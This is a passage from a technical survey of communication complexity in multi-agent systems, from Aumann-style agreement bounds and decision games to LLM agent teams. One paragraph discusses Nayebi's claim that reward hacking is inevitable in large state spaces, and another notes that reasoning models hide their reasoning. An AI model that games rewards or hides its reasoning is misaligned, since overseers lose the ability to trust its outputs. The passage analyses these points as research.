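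For ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is even larger, at about 12.5 trillion. Much of that comes from assuming that messages travel around a ring, and Nayebi notes that other arrangements do better. Nayebi's calculation also uses δ² where Aaronson states his result with δ. Using δ and sending messages through a hub reduces the second term to about 100 million.

Nayebi also proves three lower bounds, each for a narrower class of protocols than the one before.

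| Protocols covered | Bits needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| All | *MN*² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave beliefs closer together, by a set factor, than the priors were | *MN*²(ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those in which each bit changes any likelihood by at most a fixed factor, and which build the common prior in a prescribed way | *MN*²(*D*ν + log(1/ε)) |

The factor *N*² is doubtful. An earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), takes a plain sum of all the agents' inputs as the quantity to estimate. Two agents need about log(1/ε) bits to agree on such a sum. The proof multiplies this by the number of pairs, which would be right if each pair needed its own conversation, but one message can serve many pairs.

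Suppose 100 agents each hold a number between 0 and 1 and must agree on the total to within 0.01. Each of 99 agents rounds its number to 14 bits and sends it to the hundredth, which adds the numbers and sends the total back to each agent in 21 bits. The rounding errors add up to less than 0.01. This takes 99 × 35 = 3,465 bits, whereas log₂(1/0.01) bits for each of the 4,950 pairs of agents comes to about 33,000. Constant factors could explain a gap of this size, but this gap keeps widening as the team grows. For *N* agents and an allowed error of ε, the number of bits sent grows as *N* log(*N*/ε), while the claimed lower bound grows as *N*² log(1/ε).

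The valid argument is based on the number of agents. Each agent must send about log(1/ε) bits because no other agent knows its number, so the team must send at least an amount proportional to *N* log(1/ε). Dividing the total by 100, so that it lies between 0 and 1 as the framework requires, makes the task even easier. If the numbers are independent and spread evenly, an agent's own number changes its estimate of the average by at most 0.01, so all 100 agents' estimates agree within 0.01 before they communicate.

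Aaronson's bound for teams supports the same conclusion. When agents with a common prior communicate through a hub, the number of messages grows only in proportion to *N* for fixed ε and δ, whatever quantity they are estimating. In a talk in June 2026, Nayebi still described the *N*² in the third lower bound as the number of pairs of agents. That bound covers only restricted protocols, so a hub may reduce their communication less.

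The factor *M* is better justified, because agents need separate information about each independent objective. But communication proportional to *M* is modest unless the number of objectives is enormous. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable relies on cases such as one objective for every state. The bounds are for objectives constructed to be hard, so they don't show that people's actual values are that hard to agree on.

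Agents with limited computing power do much worse. Nayebi calculates that even two agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose requirements (ε = δ = 1/2) would need around 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps to imitate perfect Bayesians. This is an upper bound for one method, so faster methods may exist. A separate result shows that, under every protocol of the same sampling type, two agents whose priors differ only on a rare state need about 1/ν samples to notice the difference, and for some priors this number is exponential in *D*.

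Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. The result shows that random checks will miss some rare states, but whether a system exploits those states depends on how it was trained and which states it can reach. The proof doesn't cover either factor.

According to Nayebi, agents need less communication when they have few objectives, already share a prior, or can restrict which states matter. A shared prior removes the term in *D* from the upper bound. For large state spaces, Nayebi recommends concentrating checks on the states most important for safety instead of covering all states evenly. Agents may need to agree only on the best action or on a particular measure of risk. Nayebi leaves open whether agreeing on a risk measure would take less communication than agreeing on full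 expected scores.

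## Sending only what a good decision requires

Agents who need to choose a good action can often stop communicating well before they agree on every probability relevant to the choice. If they can also accept some mistakes, they may do nearly as well while sending far fewer bits than an exact answer requires.

### The communication game

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off as a game. Alice and Bob each make a private observation, ω_A and ω_B, drawn jointly from a distribution μ that everyone knows. The observations may be correlated. Alice and Bob exchange bits, then a third agent, Charlie, who has no private information, reads the transcript and chooses one of *m* actions. All three receive the same reward *r*, a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the action and both observations.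 Alice can also represent an early stage of one agent's work, which has to leave short notes for a later stage.

The communication complexity of a game *G* at target α is the length of the shortest protocol with an expected reward of at least α:

$$CC_\alpha(G) = \min_{\pi}\Big\{\,|\pi| \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[r(\pi(\omega_A,\omega_B);\,\omega_A,\omega_B)\big] \ge \alpha \Big\}$$

Here |π| is the largest number of bits that protocol π can use, and π(ω_A, ω_B) is the action that Charlie takes. If no protocol reaches α, then CC_α is infinite. CC without a subscript means that α is the highest expected reward possible for someone who sees both observations. Having Alice or Bob act instead of Charlie would make little difference, since it would reduce the communication by at most the ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ bits needed to name an action.

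Suppose a parcel contains either the exact connector a customer ordered or a near match, and only Bob knows which. Only Alice knows whether the customer needs it today or can wait. Charlie can ship the parcel or reorder the part. The four cases are equally likely.

| Alice \ Bob | Exact type | Near match |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs it today** | Ship 1, reorder 0 | Ship 0.6, reorder 0.2 |
| **Can wait** | Ship 1, reorder 0 | Ship 0.2, reorder 1 |

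Without messages, Charlie should always ship, which earns (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.2)/4 = 0.7 on average. If Bob sends one bit, Charlie ships exact types for a reward of 1 and reorders near matches for an average of 0.6, so the overall average is 0.8. A bit from Alice alone doesn't raise the average, because shipping is the better choice whichever answer she gives. If both send a bit, Charlie reorders only when the part is a near match and the customer can wait, which earns 0.9 on average. So CC_α is 0 for targets up to 0.7, 1 for targets above 0.7 and up to 0.8, 2 for targets above 0.8 and up to 0.9, and infinite beyond that.

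### Finding a short protocol

Four cases are easy to check by hand, but larger games are much harder, even when one bit from each agent is enough. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a shelf number from 1 to 1,000, the numbers are either equal or adjacent, and Charlie must say which. Sending both numbers takes 20 bits, but two bits are enough if Alice and Bob each send only whether their number is odd or even. A person may notice this, but for a program that has only the table of rewards, there are 2⁹⁹⁹ possible ways to split Alice's shelves into two groups.

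Bedaywi and colleagues avoid this search by building the groups step by step:

1. Put all of Alice's observations in one group and all of Bob's in another. For each action, make a table of its rewards. Then make a copy in which every entry is the average reward for its block, where a block is one of Alice's groups crossed with one of Bob's.
2. Look for an action and a rectangle for which the original and the copy give total rewards, weighted by probability, that differ by more than a small tolerance ε.
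3. If there is one, split Alice's groups according to whether an observation is in the rectangle's rows, and Bob's according to its columns. Recompute the averages and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop. In play, Alice and Bob tell Charlie which groups their observations are in, and Charlie takes the action with the best average for that block.

Finding the worst rectangle exactly is hard, but a polynomial-time method by Noga Alon and Assaf Naor finds one at least a fixed fraction as bad.

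The splitting ends for much the same reason that Aaronson's conversations do. Each split raises the mean square of the averages by an amount proportional to ε², and that mean square cannot exceed the mean square of the rewards themselves. After O(1/ε²) splits, no bad rectangle remains, however many observations there are. For each split, each agent sends one bit to indicate whether its observation is in the new set.

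Charlie can be compared with the best protocol that uses *k* = CC_α bits, which divides the table into at most 2ᵏ rectangles and takes one action in each. Replacing the rewards with averages changes the total in each rectangle by at most ε, so this protocol still earns at least α − 2ᵏε in the averaged game. Charlie's choice is the best possible in the averaged game, so it earns at least as much there. It earns the same in the real game, because each averaged entry is the true average over the block that Charlie acts on. Setting ε = δ/2ᵏ therefore guarantees a reward of at least α − δ. The number of bits is proportional to 4ᵏ/δ², or to *m*2ᵏ/δ² if there are few actions, and doesn't depend on the number of observations.

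The constants are large. To come within 0.1 of the best one-bit protocol, the proof allows up to about 444,000 bits from each agent, or about 1,300 if the search for rectangles uses random choices. An agent with a billion possible observations could send the one it saw in 30 bits. The method must read the whole table of rewards, so in any game small enough for a computer to read, agents could send their full observations in fewer bits than the guarantee allows. The actual number of splits may be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem only describes how the amount of communication grows.

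### Why quick methods can need exponentially more bits

The number of bits in this guarantee is exponential in CC_α. Bedaywi and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, some exponential increase is unavoidable for polynomial-time methods that must always earn the full reward. If P = NP, fast methods would exist for many problems that theorists believe have none.

The proof uses graph colouring. Alice and Bob each get a point in a network, either the same point or two linked points, and Charlie must say which. If the points can be coloured with 32 colours so that linked points always differ, six bits are enough. Alice can send her point's colour in five bits, and Bob can reply with one bit for whether his point has the same colour.

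Any protocol that is always right also gives a colouring, in which each point's colour is the transcript produced when both agents hold that point. As in the lower bound for equality, two linked points can't share a colour, because Charlie would then call them the same. An ℓ-bit protocol therefore gives a colouring with at most 2^ℓ colours.

Marcin Wrochna and Stanislav Živný proved that finding a colouring with about 600 million colours is NP-hard, even for a network that needs only 32. Since 2²⁹ is about 537 million, any polynomial-time method must sometimes produce protocols of 30 bits or more where six would do, unless P = NP. In general, the length of the protocols such methods produce grows in proportion to 2^CC, where CC is the communication complexity.

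This result doesn't rule out short protocols that a computer can find quickly and earn slightly less than the full reward. It also relies on correlated observations, because Alice and Bob always hold either the same point or two linked points. If the observations were independent and each pair of observations had one right action, a proof that the minimum number of bits is hard to estimate would refute the log-rank conjecture. Bedaywi and colleagues therefore suspect that such a proof would be extremely difficult and efficient methods might avoid the exponential increase in this case.

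### Agreeing on a poor action

Alice and Bob could also each announce the action they think best until they agree, as in Aumann agreement. As with estimates, they may agree on a poor one. Suppose each holds a random number from 0 to 31, and Charlie must name the sum modulo 32. A right answer earns 0.99, or 1 if the sum is 0. Alice and Bob each consider every sum equally likely, so both announce 0 because a right answer of 0 earns slightly more. They agree at once but earn only 1/32 on average. Exchanging their numbers would take ten bits and earn them at least 0.99.

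In this game CC is 10, and 1/32 equals 2^(−CC/2). Bedaywi and colleagues prove that agreement between two agents never does much worse than 2^(−CC/2) if rewards are never negative and the agreement is lasting, meaning that further announcements would reveal nothing new.

To prove this, take the best protocol, which divides the table into *N* ≤ 2^CC rectangles. The protocol's action in a rectangle can't earn more there than the agreed action earns over the full rows the rectangle spans, since Alice would otherwise prefer the protocol's action for at least one of those rows. The same is true of Bob and the columns. The protocol's reward in the rectangle is therefore at most the square root of the product of the row total and the column total. Because the rectangles tile the table, these products add up to *u*², where *u* is the agreed action's expected reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,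 the sum of the *N* square roots is at most √*N* × *u*, so *u* is at least the protocol's total reward divided by √*N*.

With more agents the guarantee gets weaker. For ten agents, the exponent −CC/2 becomes −9CC/10.

Lasting agreement can also take a long time. In the shelf game, suppose it is 1.5 times as likely that both agents hold shelf 400 as that Alice holds 400 and Bob 401, and that the same ratio applies to every other shelf and neighbour. An agent with shelf 400 puts the chance that the numbers are equal at 1.5/3.5, or 43%, and announces "different". Only an agent on shelf 1 or 1,000 would announce "same", because those shelves have only one neighbour, which raises the chance to 60%. Each round of "different" rules out only the two end shelves that remain. If both agents hold shelf 400, they agree on the wrong answer for 399 rounds and switch to the right one in round 400. By then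 they have exchanged 800 bits, when two would have been enough.

Weak learnability, the condition under which agreement leads to good decisions, rules out such cases. Bedaywi and colleagues show that it also guarantees a short protocol. If there are two actions, the target is 0.9, and one agent can always improve the reward by at least 0.05 whenever the reward is below the target, then CC_α is at most 36 bits. Their grouping method therefore covers these games as well as others where agreement fails. But it requires the full distribution and the table of rewards, whereas calibrated agents don't need a prior.

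### Planning when messages have a price

A communication game ends after one action, but many teams have to act repeatedly while their situation changes. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) explains decentralised decision processes with the example of two rovers on Mars trying to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but can't see the other, and a move sometimes fails. At each step, every agent makes its own observation and chooses an action. The actions together determine a shared reward and the probabilities of the next state. A plan specifies what each agent does after every possible sequence of observations and messages.

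In the version with communication, each agent may also send a message at every step. Staying silent is free, and any other message has a price, which may stand for bandwidth, the risk that a competitor overhears, or the work of computing the message. The team wants to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(R(s_t, a_t) - C(\sigma_t)\big)\right]$$

where *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *a*ₜ the agents' actions, σₜ their messages, *R* the reward and *C* the price. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, work with a similar model, in which messages arrive instantly and without errors. They determine how hard it is to find the best plan for a limited number of steps.

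| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages with a price | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together leave some doubt | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No agent observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Computers can solve P-complete problems in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems, and theorists have proved that none exists for NEXP-complete problems.

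Planning without free messages is hard because each agent's actions must fit whatever the other agents may have seen. With two possible observations per step, an agent has 1,024 possible histories after ten steps. If it can take two actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign an action to each history, for that step alone. With free messages, Pynadath and Tambe prove that the agents can do no better than share every observation. The team then plans like a single agent that receives all the observations. If each message carries a penalty, the worst case is no easier than without messages, because the penalty may be so large that the best plan is to send none.

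Some tasks are easier even without messages. If the rovers' movements and observations don't affect each other and each always knows its own position, the problem is only NP-complete, because a rover can choose its move using only its current position and the time. If there is also a single meeting place and every move costs the same, each rover can take its own quickest route, and the problem is P-complete. With several possible meeting places, a rover that falls behind may do better to head for a different one, and then it matters what the other rover knows.

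### When a message is worth its price

An agent should send a message only if it raises the team's expected reward by more than the penalty for sending it. That gain can depend on the replies. In the parcel game, suppose each message carries a penalty of 0.24 and silence carries none. If Bob has a near match and stays silent, Charlie ships it for an average reward of 0.4. If Bob reports the near match and nobody else sends anything, Charlie reorders for an average reward of 0.6 before the penalty. The gain of 0.2 is less than the penalty.

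However, Alice can reply whenever the customer can wait, so Charlie reorders if she replies and ships if she doesn't, which earns 0.8 on average. Bob's message costs 0.24, and Alice's reply adds 0.12 on average because she sends it half the time. Together they cost 0.36 and gain 0.4, so Bob should send his message, although a rule that looked only one message ahead would keep him silent. The general problem is hard because the team has to plan the rest of the conversation to value a message correctly.

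Pynadath and Tambe derive a criterion for optimal communication that applies in any domain and use it to assess existing rules for teamwork. The influential joint intentions theory requires team members to establish mutual belief at key moments but ignores the cost of communicating. Tambe's own system, STEAM, weighed that cost and sent messages selectively, but the analysis showed that it still tended to send unnecessary ones in a significant range of domains. Pynadath and Tambe also developed a coordination algorithm that outperformed the existing strategies but ran less efficiently.

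### How many bits it takes to keep a system stable

Some tasks need a steady supply of bits for as long as they last. Suppose a drone's distance from its target position triples at every step unless it corrects itself. A camera on the ground measures the error and sends the drone *R* bits per step. If the drone knows that its error lies in an interval of width *W*, the bits can tell it which of 2^*R* equal parts contains the error. The drone corrects for the middle of that part, and the remaining uncertainty then triples to 3*W*/2^*R*. The interval shrinks only if 2^*R* is greater than 3. In general, if the error grows by a factor *a* at each step, the drone needs

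$$R > \log_2 |a|$$

For the drone, that is about 1.58 bits per step. If the interval starts 2 metres wide, two bits per step reduce it to 11 centimetres after ten steps, while one bit per step lets it grow to 115 metres. The rate can be an average, so five bits every three steps are enough (2⁵ = 32 is more than 3³ = 27), but three bits every two steps are not (2³ = 8 is less than 3² = 9). With too few bits, more computing power wouldn't help, because the drone lacks the information. If *a* is between −1 and 1, errors shrink by themselves and no bits are needed.

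A larger system can have several independent components of error, each with its own growth factor λᵢ. If several sensors report to one controller, Yüksel gives the minimum total rate as the sum of log₂|λᵢ| over the components that grow. The required rate can be higher if there is no central controller and the station that detects an error can't correct it. Roughly, the bits for each component are then multiplied by the number of stations on the shortest route from one that can detect the error to one that can correct it, counting both ends. An error that triples at each step needs about 4.75 bits per step if the route has three stations. The stations don't need radio links, because one can signal to another by moving the system in a way that the other's sensors pick up.

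These limits concern only whether the error stays under control. To account for how good the control is, Yüksel defines a function that gives the lowest communication rate at which the average cost stays below a chosen level. This function is the counterpart for continuing control of CC_α, which applies to a single decision.

### How communication grows in teams of robots

Robots that move together also need to keep their information about one another up to date. *Communication Complexity of Multi-Robot Systems* (Klavins, 2002) measures the communication cost as the average number of messages per step over an endless run, so any exchange at the start is not counted.

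If each of *n* robots must always know every other robot's position to within a fixed error, all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs need regular updates. Better predictions of how robots move can make the updates less frequent, but total communication still grows as *n*². Robots usually need less information than this. To avoid a collision, a robot needs precise positions for its neighbours but only rough ones for robots far away. Klavins therefore lets the permitted error grow in proportion to distance, so a robot needs updates only a tenth as often from one ten times as far away.

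| What the robots must keep track of | Growth in messages per step | From 100 to 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Every position, to within a fixed error | *n*² | 101 times as many |
| Every position, with an error in proportion to distance, robots spread over a square | *n*^1.5 | 32 times |
| The same, robots evenly spaced in a line | *n* log *n* | 15 times |
| Only a fixed number of neighbours | *n* | 10 times |

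In another of his schemes, only a few robots may move at any time, so the positions of the others never go out of date. A moving robot can hand over its right to move, together with what it knows, in a short burst of messages. The number of messages per step then either stays constant or grows as *n*, depending on how the robots make higher-level decisions. All these figures are upper bounds from particular schemes, and Klavins left open how much communication a given task requires.

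*Safe Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Minimal Communication* (Yang, Yu and Ozay, 2025) starts from a task instead. Its vehicles have ten steps to reach their goals and must stay close enough together, despite any disturbances and measurement errors within stated limits. Each vehicle's commands are weighted sums of its own and the other vehicles' measurements.

The number of messages from vehicle 1 to vehicle 2 equals the rank of a table with a row for each of vehicle 2's commands and a column for each of vehicle 1's measurements, where each entry is the weight of that measurement in that command. If the rank is one, for example, every command uses a multiple of the same weighted sum, so vehicle 1 can send that sum as a single number. Yang and colleagues therefore look for safe controllers whose tables have the lowest total rank. Minimising rank directly is too hard, so they minimise an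 approximation to an upper bound on it.

In simulations, they compared this with an earlier method that also counts the messages inside each vehicle, from its sensors to its motors.

| Task | Messages between vehicles, earlier method | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle has weak control and large disturbances | 21 | 1 |
| Each vehicle measures its own position | 16 | 0 |
| One vehicle measures only its position relative to the other | 25 | 12 |
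| One vehicle measures east–west positions, the other north–south | 16 | 4 |
| The same, with messages delayed by two steps | 18 | 14 |
| Four vehicles, three with only relative measurements | 94 | 44 |

The counts in the last column may not be the lowest possible, because the method minimises only a stand-in for the number of messages. The supporting theory covers two vehicles and requires that disturbances to one of them never affect the other. The counts also can't be compared with the data-rate limit, because each message is a real number, which could take any number of bits.

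In the first task, no controller without communication could keep the vehicles safe, but a single message was enough because vehicle 2 moved closer to vehicle 1 than the task required. With that margin, vehicle 1 could drift without reporting its position again.

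## What language-model agents must tell each other

The bounds so far ignore computation, although it uses most of the resources of a team of language models. These teams often split a long input, such as a set of documents, so that each model reads one part. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theory to this case by counting the models' reasoning steps as well as their messages.

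### A model of a team

Each of *w* agents reads an equal part of an input of *N* tokens. All the agents are copies of one transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. At each step an agent adds one token to its text. The token may be part of the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out for itself, or it may come from another agent. Agents can send a token to one other agent or to all of them, and one agent, the manager, gives the answer. Three quantities describe the cost:

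- Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before, so it roughly measures elapsed time.
- Size is the total number of steps that all the agents take, which measures computation.
- The communication budget is the number of steps in which an agent sends a token. A broadcast counts once.

A message takes one step per token. The vocabulary may grow with the input, so a single token can name any entry in the input and carries a number of bits proportional to log *N*. This model does not count the work of reading the initial input, although users of real language models pay for it.

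The agents' computing limits matter because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can look up an entry in its text in one step. But Alireza Amiri and colleagues proved in 2025 that it must write a number of tokens proportional to a string's length to tell whether the string has an odd number of ones. An agent with unlimited computing power could do either task in a constant number of steps.

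### Two limits on every team

A team can't reduce the total computation by more than a constant factor compared with a single agent. Suppose sixteen agents take 1,000 steps in all. One agent with the whole input can imitate them in about 2,000 steps by writing two tokens for each of theirs, first the number of the agent whose turn it is and then the token that agent would have written. When it writes the second token, it attends only to text that agent would have seen.

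Some agent must also do at least an average share of the work, so

$$\frac{\text{Size}}{w} \le \text{Depth}$$

Since size can't fall by more than a constant factor, *w* agents can save time by at most a factor proportional to *w*. This assumes that one agent can hold the whole input and read it as reliably as a team. Real models often do worse on long inputs, so a team may still be more accurate.

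The second limit is on messages. Suppose a team can solve a task with at most five one-token messages, no matter how long the input is or how many agents share it. Then the team could give each agent a single token of the input. Each agent would see only that token, its own number and at most five messages, so a fixed table could list everything it might do.

A single transformer with a few extra layers can look up all these entries while it reads the input and mark where an agent would send a message. It then writes the messages in order, computing after each one how the recipients would respond. This takes a bounded number of steps because there are at most five messages, so a single agent is as fast as the team, up to a constant factor.

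The argument requires bounded communication for teams of every size. With only one message, two agents can halve the time needed to check whether a string has an odd number of ones. But for the time to keep falling as the team grows, the number of messages must grow too.

### Three kinds of task

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues find three possible combinations of speed and communication, and give a task for each.

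| Task | Depth | Communication in tokens | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an entry | Θ(1) | Θ(1) | Θ(*w*) |
| Tracking a state | O(*N*/*w* + log *w*) | Θ(*w*) | Θ(*N*) |
| Following *k* links | O(*k*) | Θ(*k*) | O(*wk*) |

In the lookup task, the input is a list of key-value pairs, and every agent knows which key to find. Suppose the first agent holds 4:C and 8:A, the second holds 6:E and 1:H, the third holds 7:D and 2:X, and the key is 7. Each agent checks its own pairs, and the third sends D to the manager. This is easier than INDEX, where the agent with the table doesn't know which entry is needed. More agents don't make the lookup faster, but they let the team handle a longer list without more messages.

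State tracking means applying a sequence of operations in order, such as moves in a chess game or swaps of five balls between five bins. The simplest case is finding a string's parity, which is whether it has an odd (1) or even (0) number of ones. Agents can combine the parities of their parts along a tree, as they do with sums. For the string 11100100, four agents with two bits each find parities of 0, 1, 1 and 0. These combine in pairs into 1 and 1, and then into 0, so the number of ones is even.

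A single agent needs about 1,024 steps to process 1,024 bits. Ignoring constants, sixteen agents need about 64 steps to process their own parts and four more to combine the results. This is close to the best possible. The depth can't be less than the size divided by the number of agents. Every agent except the manager must also send something, as in any task whose answer depends on every input.

Following a chain of facts spread among agents takes many messages and saves no time. Suppose the question is who the friend of Ben's boss is. The manager asks every agent who Ben's boss is, and the one with that fact replies "Ann". The manager then asks who Ann's friend is. Each question depends on the previous answer, so extra agents can't work ahead. They also add computation, because every agent searches its facts at every link. Sixteen agents following 20 links take at least 320 steps in total,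 while one agent that could read all the facts would need about 20.

The proof that this takes a number of messages proportional to *k* has a gap. It relies on a task in which two agents must exchange a number of bits proportional to *k*, but one token can carry about log(*N* + *k*) bits. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues account for this in their bound on depth but not in their bound on messages. A theorem by Nisan and Wigderson, about following positions back and forth between two tables, closes the gap for any fixed *k* if there are enough facts. Agents that send fewer than *k* tokens have fewer than *k* rounds, and with so few rounds they would need far more bits than those tokens can carry.

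### How Llama models did on these tasks

The experiments used Llama, a family of open models from Meta. Fixed programs controlled which agent sent what to whom. The usual baseline was a majority vote among eight agents that each read the whole input.

In the lookup test, agents running a model with eight billion parameters had to find one sentence hidden in 10,000 to 100,000 words of essays. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give results for 121 combinations of text length and sentence position, with ten runs each. The agents found the sentence in 99.6% of runs when they split the text and in 94% when they voted. Most of the difference comes from five combinations in which voting failed in all ten runs, one of them at the shortest length.

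On strings of up to 512 bits, the tree of agents beat both voting and a team in which one manager combined all the partial results, and its lead grew with the length of the string. In theory, if each voter can write only a number of tokens proportional to log *N*, the number of voters needed to get every string right grows almost exponentially with *N*. More communication reduced depth as predicted, up to a point. Beyond that, the models used more tokens because they repeated the question and explained the procedure at every call.

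Errors also build up in the tree. The final answer is wrong exactly when an odd number of calls go wrong. If each of *M* calls independently fails with probability ε, this happens with probability

$$\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^M}{2}$$

Combining 256 bits in pairs takes 255 calls, so a failure rate of 0.1% per call gives a wrong answer 20% of the time. Combining them in fours takes 85 calls and reduces the rate of wrong answers to 8%, if the longer calls are just as reliable. Groups of four worked best in the experiments.

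In the third task, agents followed chains of 4 to 20 links through 100 to 500 facts, with 20 facts per agent. Asking one question per link generally beat voting, especially on long chains. Voting sometimes did better on four-link chains, probably because each extra round of questions is another chance to fail. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length, since these often ignore a prescribed method and hide their reasoning. The experiments therefore support the predicted growth in communication only for older models on simple tasks.

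### Reporting probabilities

Agents that decide for themselves what to send can fail in ways that a fixed program rules out. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Yi-Yun Chu and Xiaobin Shen separate three requirements. The form of the message must be able to carry what the decision needs (sufficiency), agents must send the relevant facts (selection), and the reader must draw the right conclusion from them (utilisation).

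The tests used Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters and, as a check, a small Gemma model. All the cases were synthetic, so the exact probability of each outcome was known. The measure was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, in units called nats. A 50% forecast for a coin flip has a log loss of 0.693 nats, or one bit.

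Suppose agents report only how likely they think an outcome is, and a rule combines their reports. Even if every report is exactly right, the combined forecast can be worse than one based on all the evidence. Chu and Shen calculate the loss as

$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U)$$

where *Y* is the outcome, *S* is what all the agents know, *U* is their private evidence and *P*\* is the list of exact probabilities they would report. *H* is the uncertainty that remains, which is also the lowest average log loss that anyone could achieve. In the connector task with two equally likely types, both agents always report 50%, so the loss is the full 0.693 nats.

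The loss is zero when the agents' evidence is independent once the outcome is known. The combined odds are then

$$O = \frac{O_1 O_2 \cdots O_n}{O_S^{\,n-1}}$$

where *Oᵢ* is agent *i*'s odds and *O_S* is the odds from the shared information alone. Suppose a shared inspection gives odds of 3 to 1 that a machine is faulty, and three private sensors that are right 70% of the time all indicate a fault. Each agent's odds are 7 to 1. Multiplying them gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² gives the right odds, about 38 to 1.

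In a monitoring task of this kind, combining either Qwen model's reports with this formula gave the exact probability in all 32 cases. When agents had to decide whether a product's connector, capacity and temperature rating met an order's requirements, the formula gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases with each of the three models. When the agents forwarded the specifications instead, the reader got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their 16 errors came from sending probabilities rather than specifications.

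A third task varied how much was lost by reporting probabilities instead of the full evidence. Each of two agents had a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code that meant nothing without the other agent's bit. In nine settings with predicted losses from 0 to 0.693 nats, the larger Qwen model's measured loss was within 0.020 nats of the prediction. The formula for the predicted loss is a mathematical identity, so this agreement tests the model more than the theory. It shows that the model calculated its own probabilities and read the full evidence almost perfectly. The smaller Qwen model often did not do this well. It gave 19 invalid answers in 288 cases when it had all the facts, and these were penalized so heavily that it did better with reported probabilities than with all the facts in six of the nine settings.

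### Choosing what to send

The selection test was a version of INDEX. One agent knew an error code, and the other had a manual that listed whether the machine needed service for each of 16 or 64 codes. Messages could total at most 64 tokens. Each entry took about seven tokens, so a fixed program that sent entries without knowing the code could fit only seven entries.

| What the agents did | Right answers in 100 cases |
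|---|---|
| A program sent as many entries as fit | 74 |
| The smaller Qwen model chose which entries to send | 66 |
| The larger Qwen model chose which entries to send | 69 |
| The agent with the code asked first, either Qwen model | 100 |

The program's seven entries included the right one in only 29 cases, and the reader had to guess in the others. The models did worse than the program partly because they sent fewer entries than would fit, averaging 2.8 for the smaller model and 4.9 for the larger. When both agents knew the code from the start, the program's score also rose to 100. For the larger model, asking first reduced log loss by 0.484 nats more when the code was private than when it was public (95% interval 0.421 to 0.548).

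Asking first no longer had this advantage when the program wrote the manual in hexadecimal, where each character stands for four yes-or-no entries. A manual with 64 entries and the code then took at most 33 tokens, and the larger model answered all 50 sampled cases correctly, as it did when the agents asked first. The lower bound for INDEX still holds, but 64 bits are too few for it to matter with this budget.

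The benefit of asking first also depends on whether the agents ask. Gemma left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, compared with 37 when the program sent entries. The reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry. The smaller Qwen model occasionally left out the code when it had a larger token budget, and the reader then usually guessed confidently.

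The way agents share a budget can also cause omissions. In the product task, the Qwen models answered only 50 and 53 of 60 cases correctly when they spoke in turn. The first speaker had 21 tokens and was advised to send at most two facts, although it had three relevant ones that would have fit.

### Using what arrives

A manual with 1,024 entries fits into about 250 tokens in hexadecimal. With a budget of 256 tokens, the larger Qwen model received the whole manual and the code, but it answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly when it could use up to 4,096 tokens to reason. When Chu and Shen raised this limit to 32,768 tokens and kept the prompts identical, it answered all 25 correctly. The message already contained enough information, but the model needed more computation to use it.

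With the original limit, asking first also gave 25 right answers and delivered the fewest tokens, only 28. But it took three model calls instead of one and processed about 42,600 tokens per case, about eight times the 5,100 for the full manual.

The difference between 22 and 25 is three cases, and each main condition was run once. Larger models may well avoid the missing questions and misread tables, but they can't avoid the loss from reporting probabilities, because the reports don't contain the missing information. On less artificial tasks, more capable models don't reliably do better. *Consilience* (2026) cites a benchmark in which teams built from 15 models often settled on a wrong answer even though their members together had enough information, and model size didn't reliably predict success. In another large benchmark, *SILO-BENCH* (2026), no team with more than 50 agents solved any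 of the hardest tasks.

### Summaries for limited readers

Many systems have one model read a lot of material and send a short summary to another model, which acts on it. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) rates such summaries by how many bits about the original they carry per token. That measure counts all information equally, whether or not it matters for the decision.

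Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard, Bayes sufficiency, in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*. A summary is Bayes-sufficient if a perfect reasoner who has read it would learn nothing more about the right action from the original. They prove that a limited reader may still do far better with the original than with a much shorter Bayes-sufficient summary.

For example, suppose the original contains a number from 0 to 7 along with irrelevant details, and the right answer is yes if the number is at least 4. The reader can only compare a number with a threshold. Given the original, it uses a threshold of 4 and is always right. The summary drops the details and recodes the numbers, so that 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 2, 4 and 6, while 4, 5, 6 and 7 become 1, 3, 5 and 7. The summary still determines the answer, which is yes when the new number is odd. But any threshold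 now gets at least three of the eight numbers wrong, and the error rate approaches one half as the range of numbers grows.

This reader is much weaker than a language model, and the code is deliberately awkward. A model with enough room to reason could decode it, as Qwen did with the hexadecimal manual. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the effect of a message's form varied by task. When they rewrote messages in coded forms that kept the same target, accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark, by 6 on one for finding relevant code and by 3.5 on one for using software tools, but did not change on one for calling functions.

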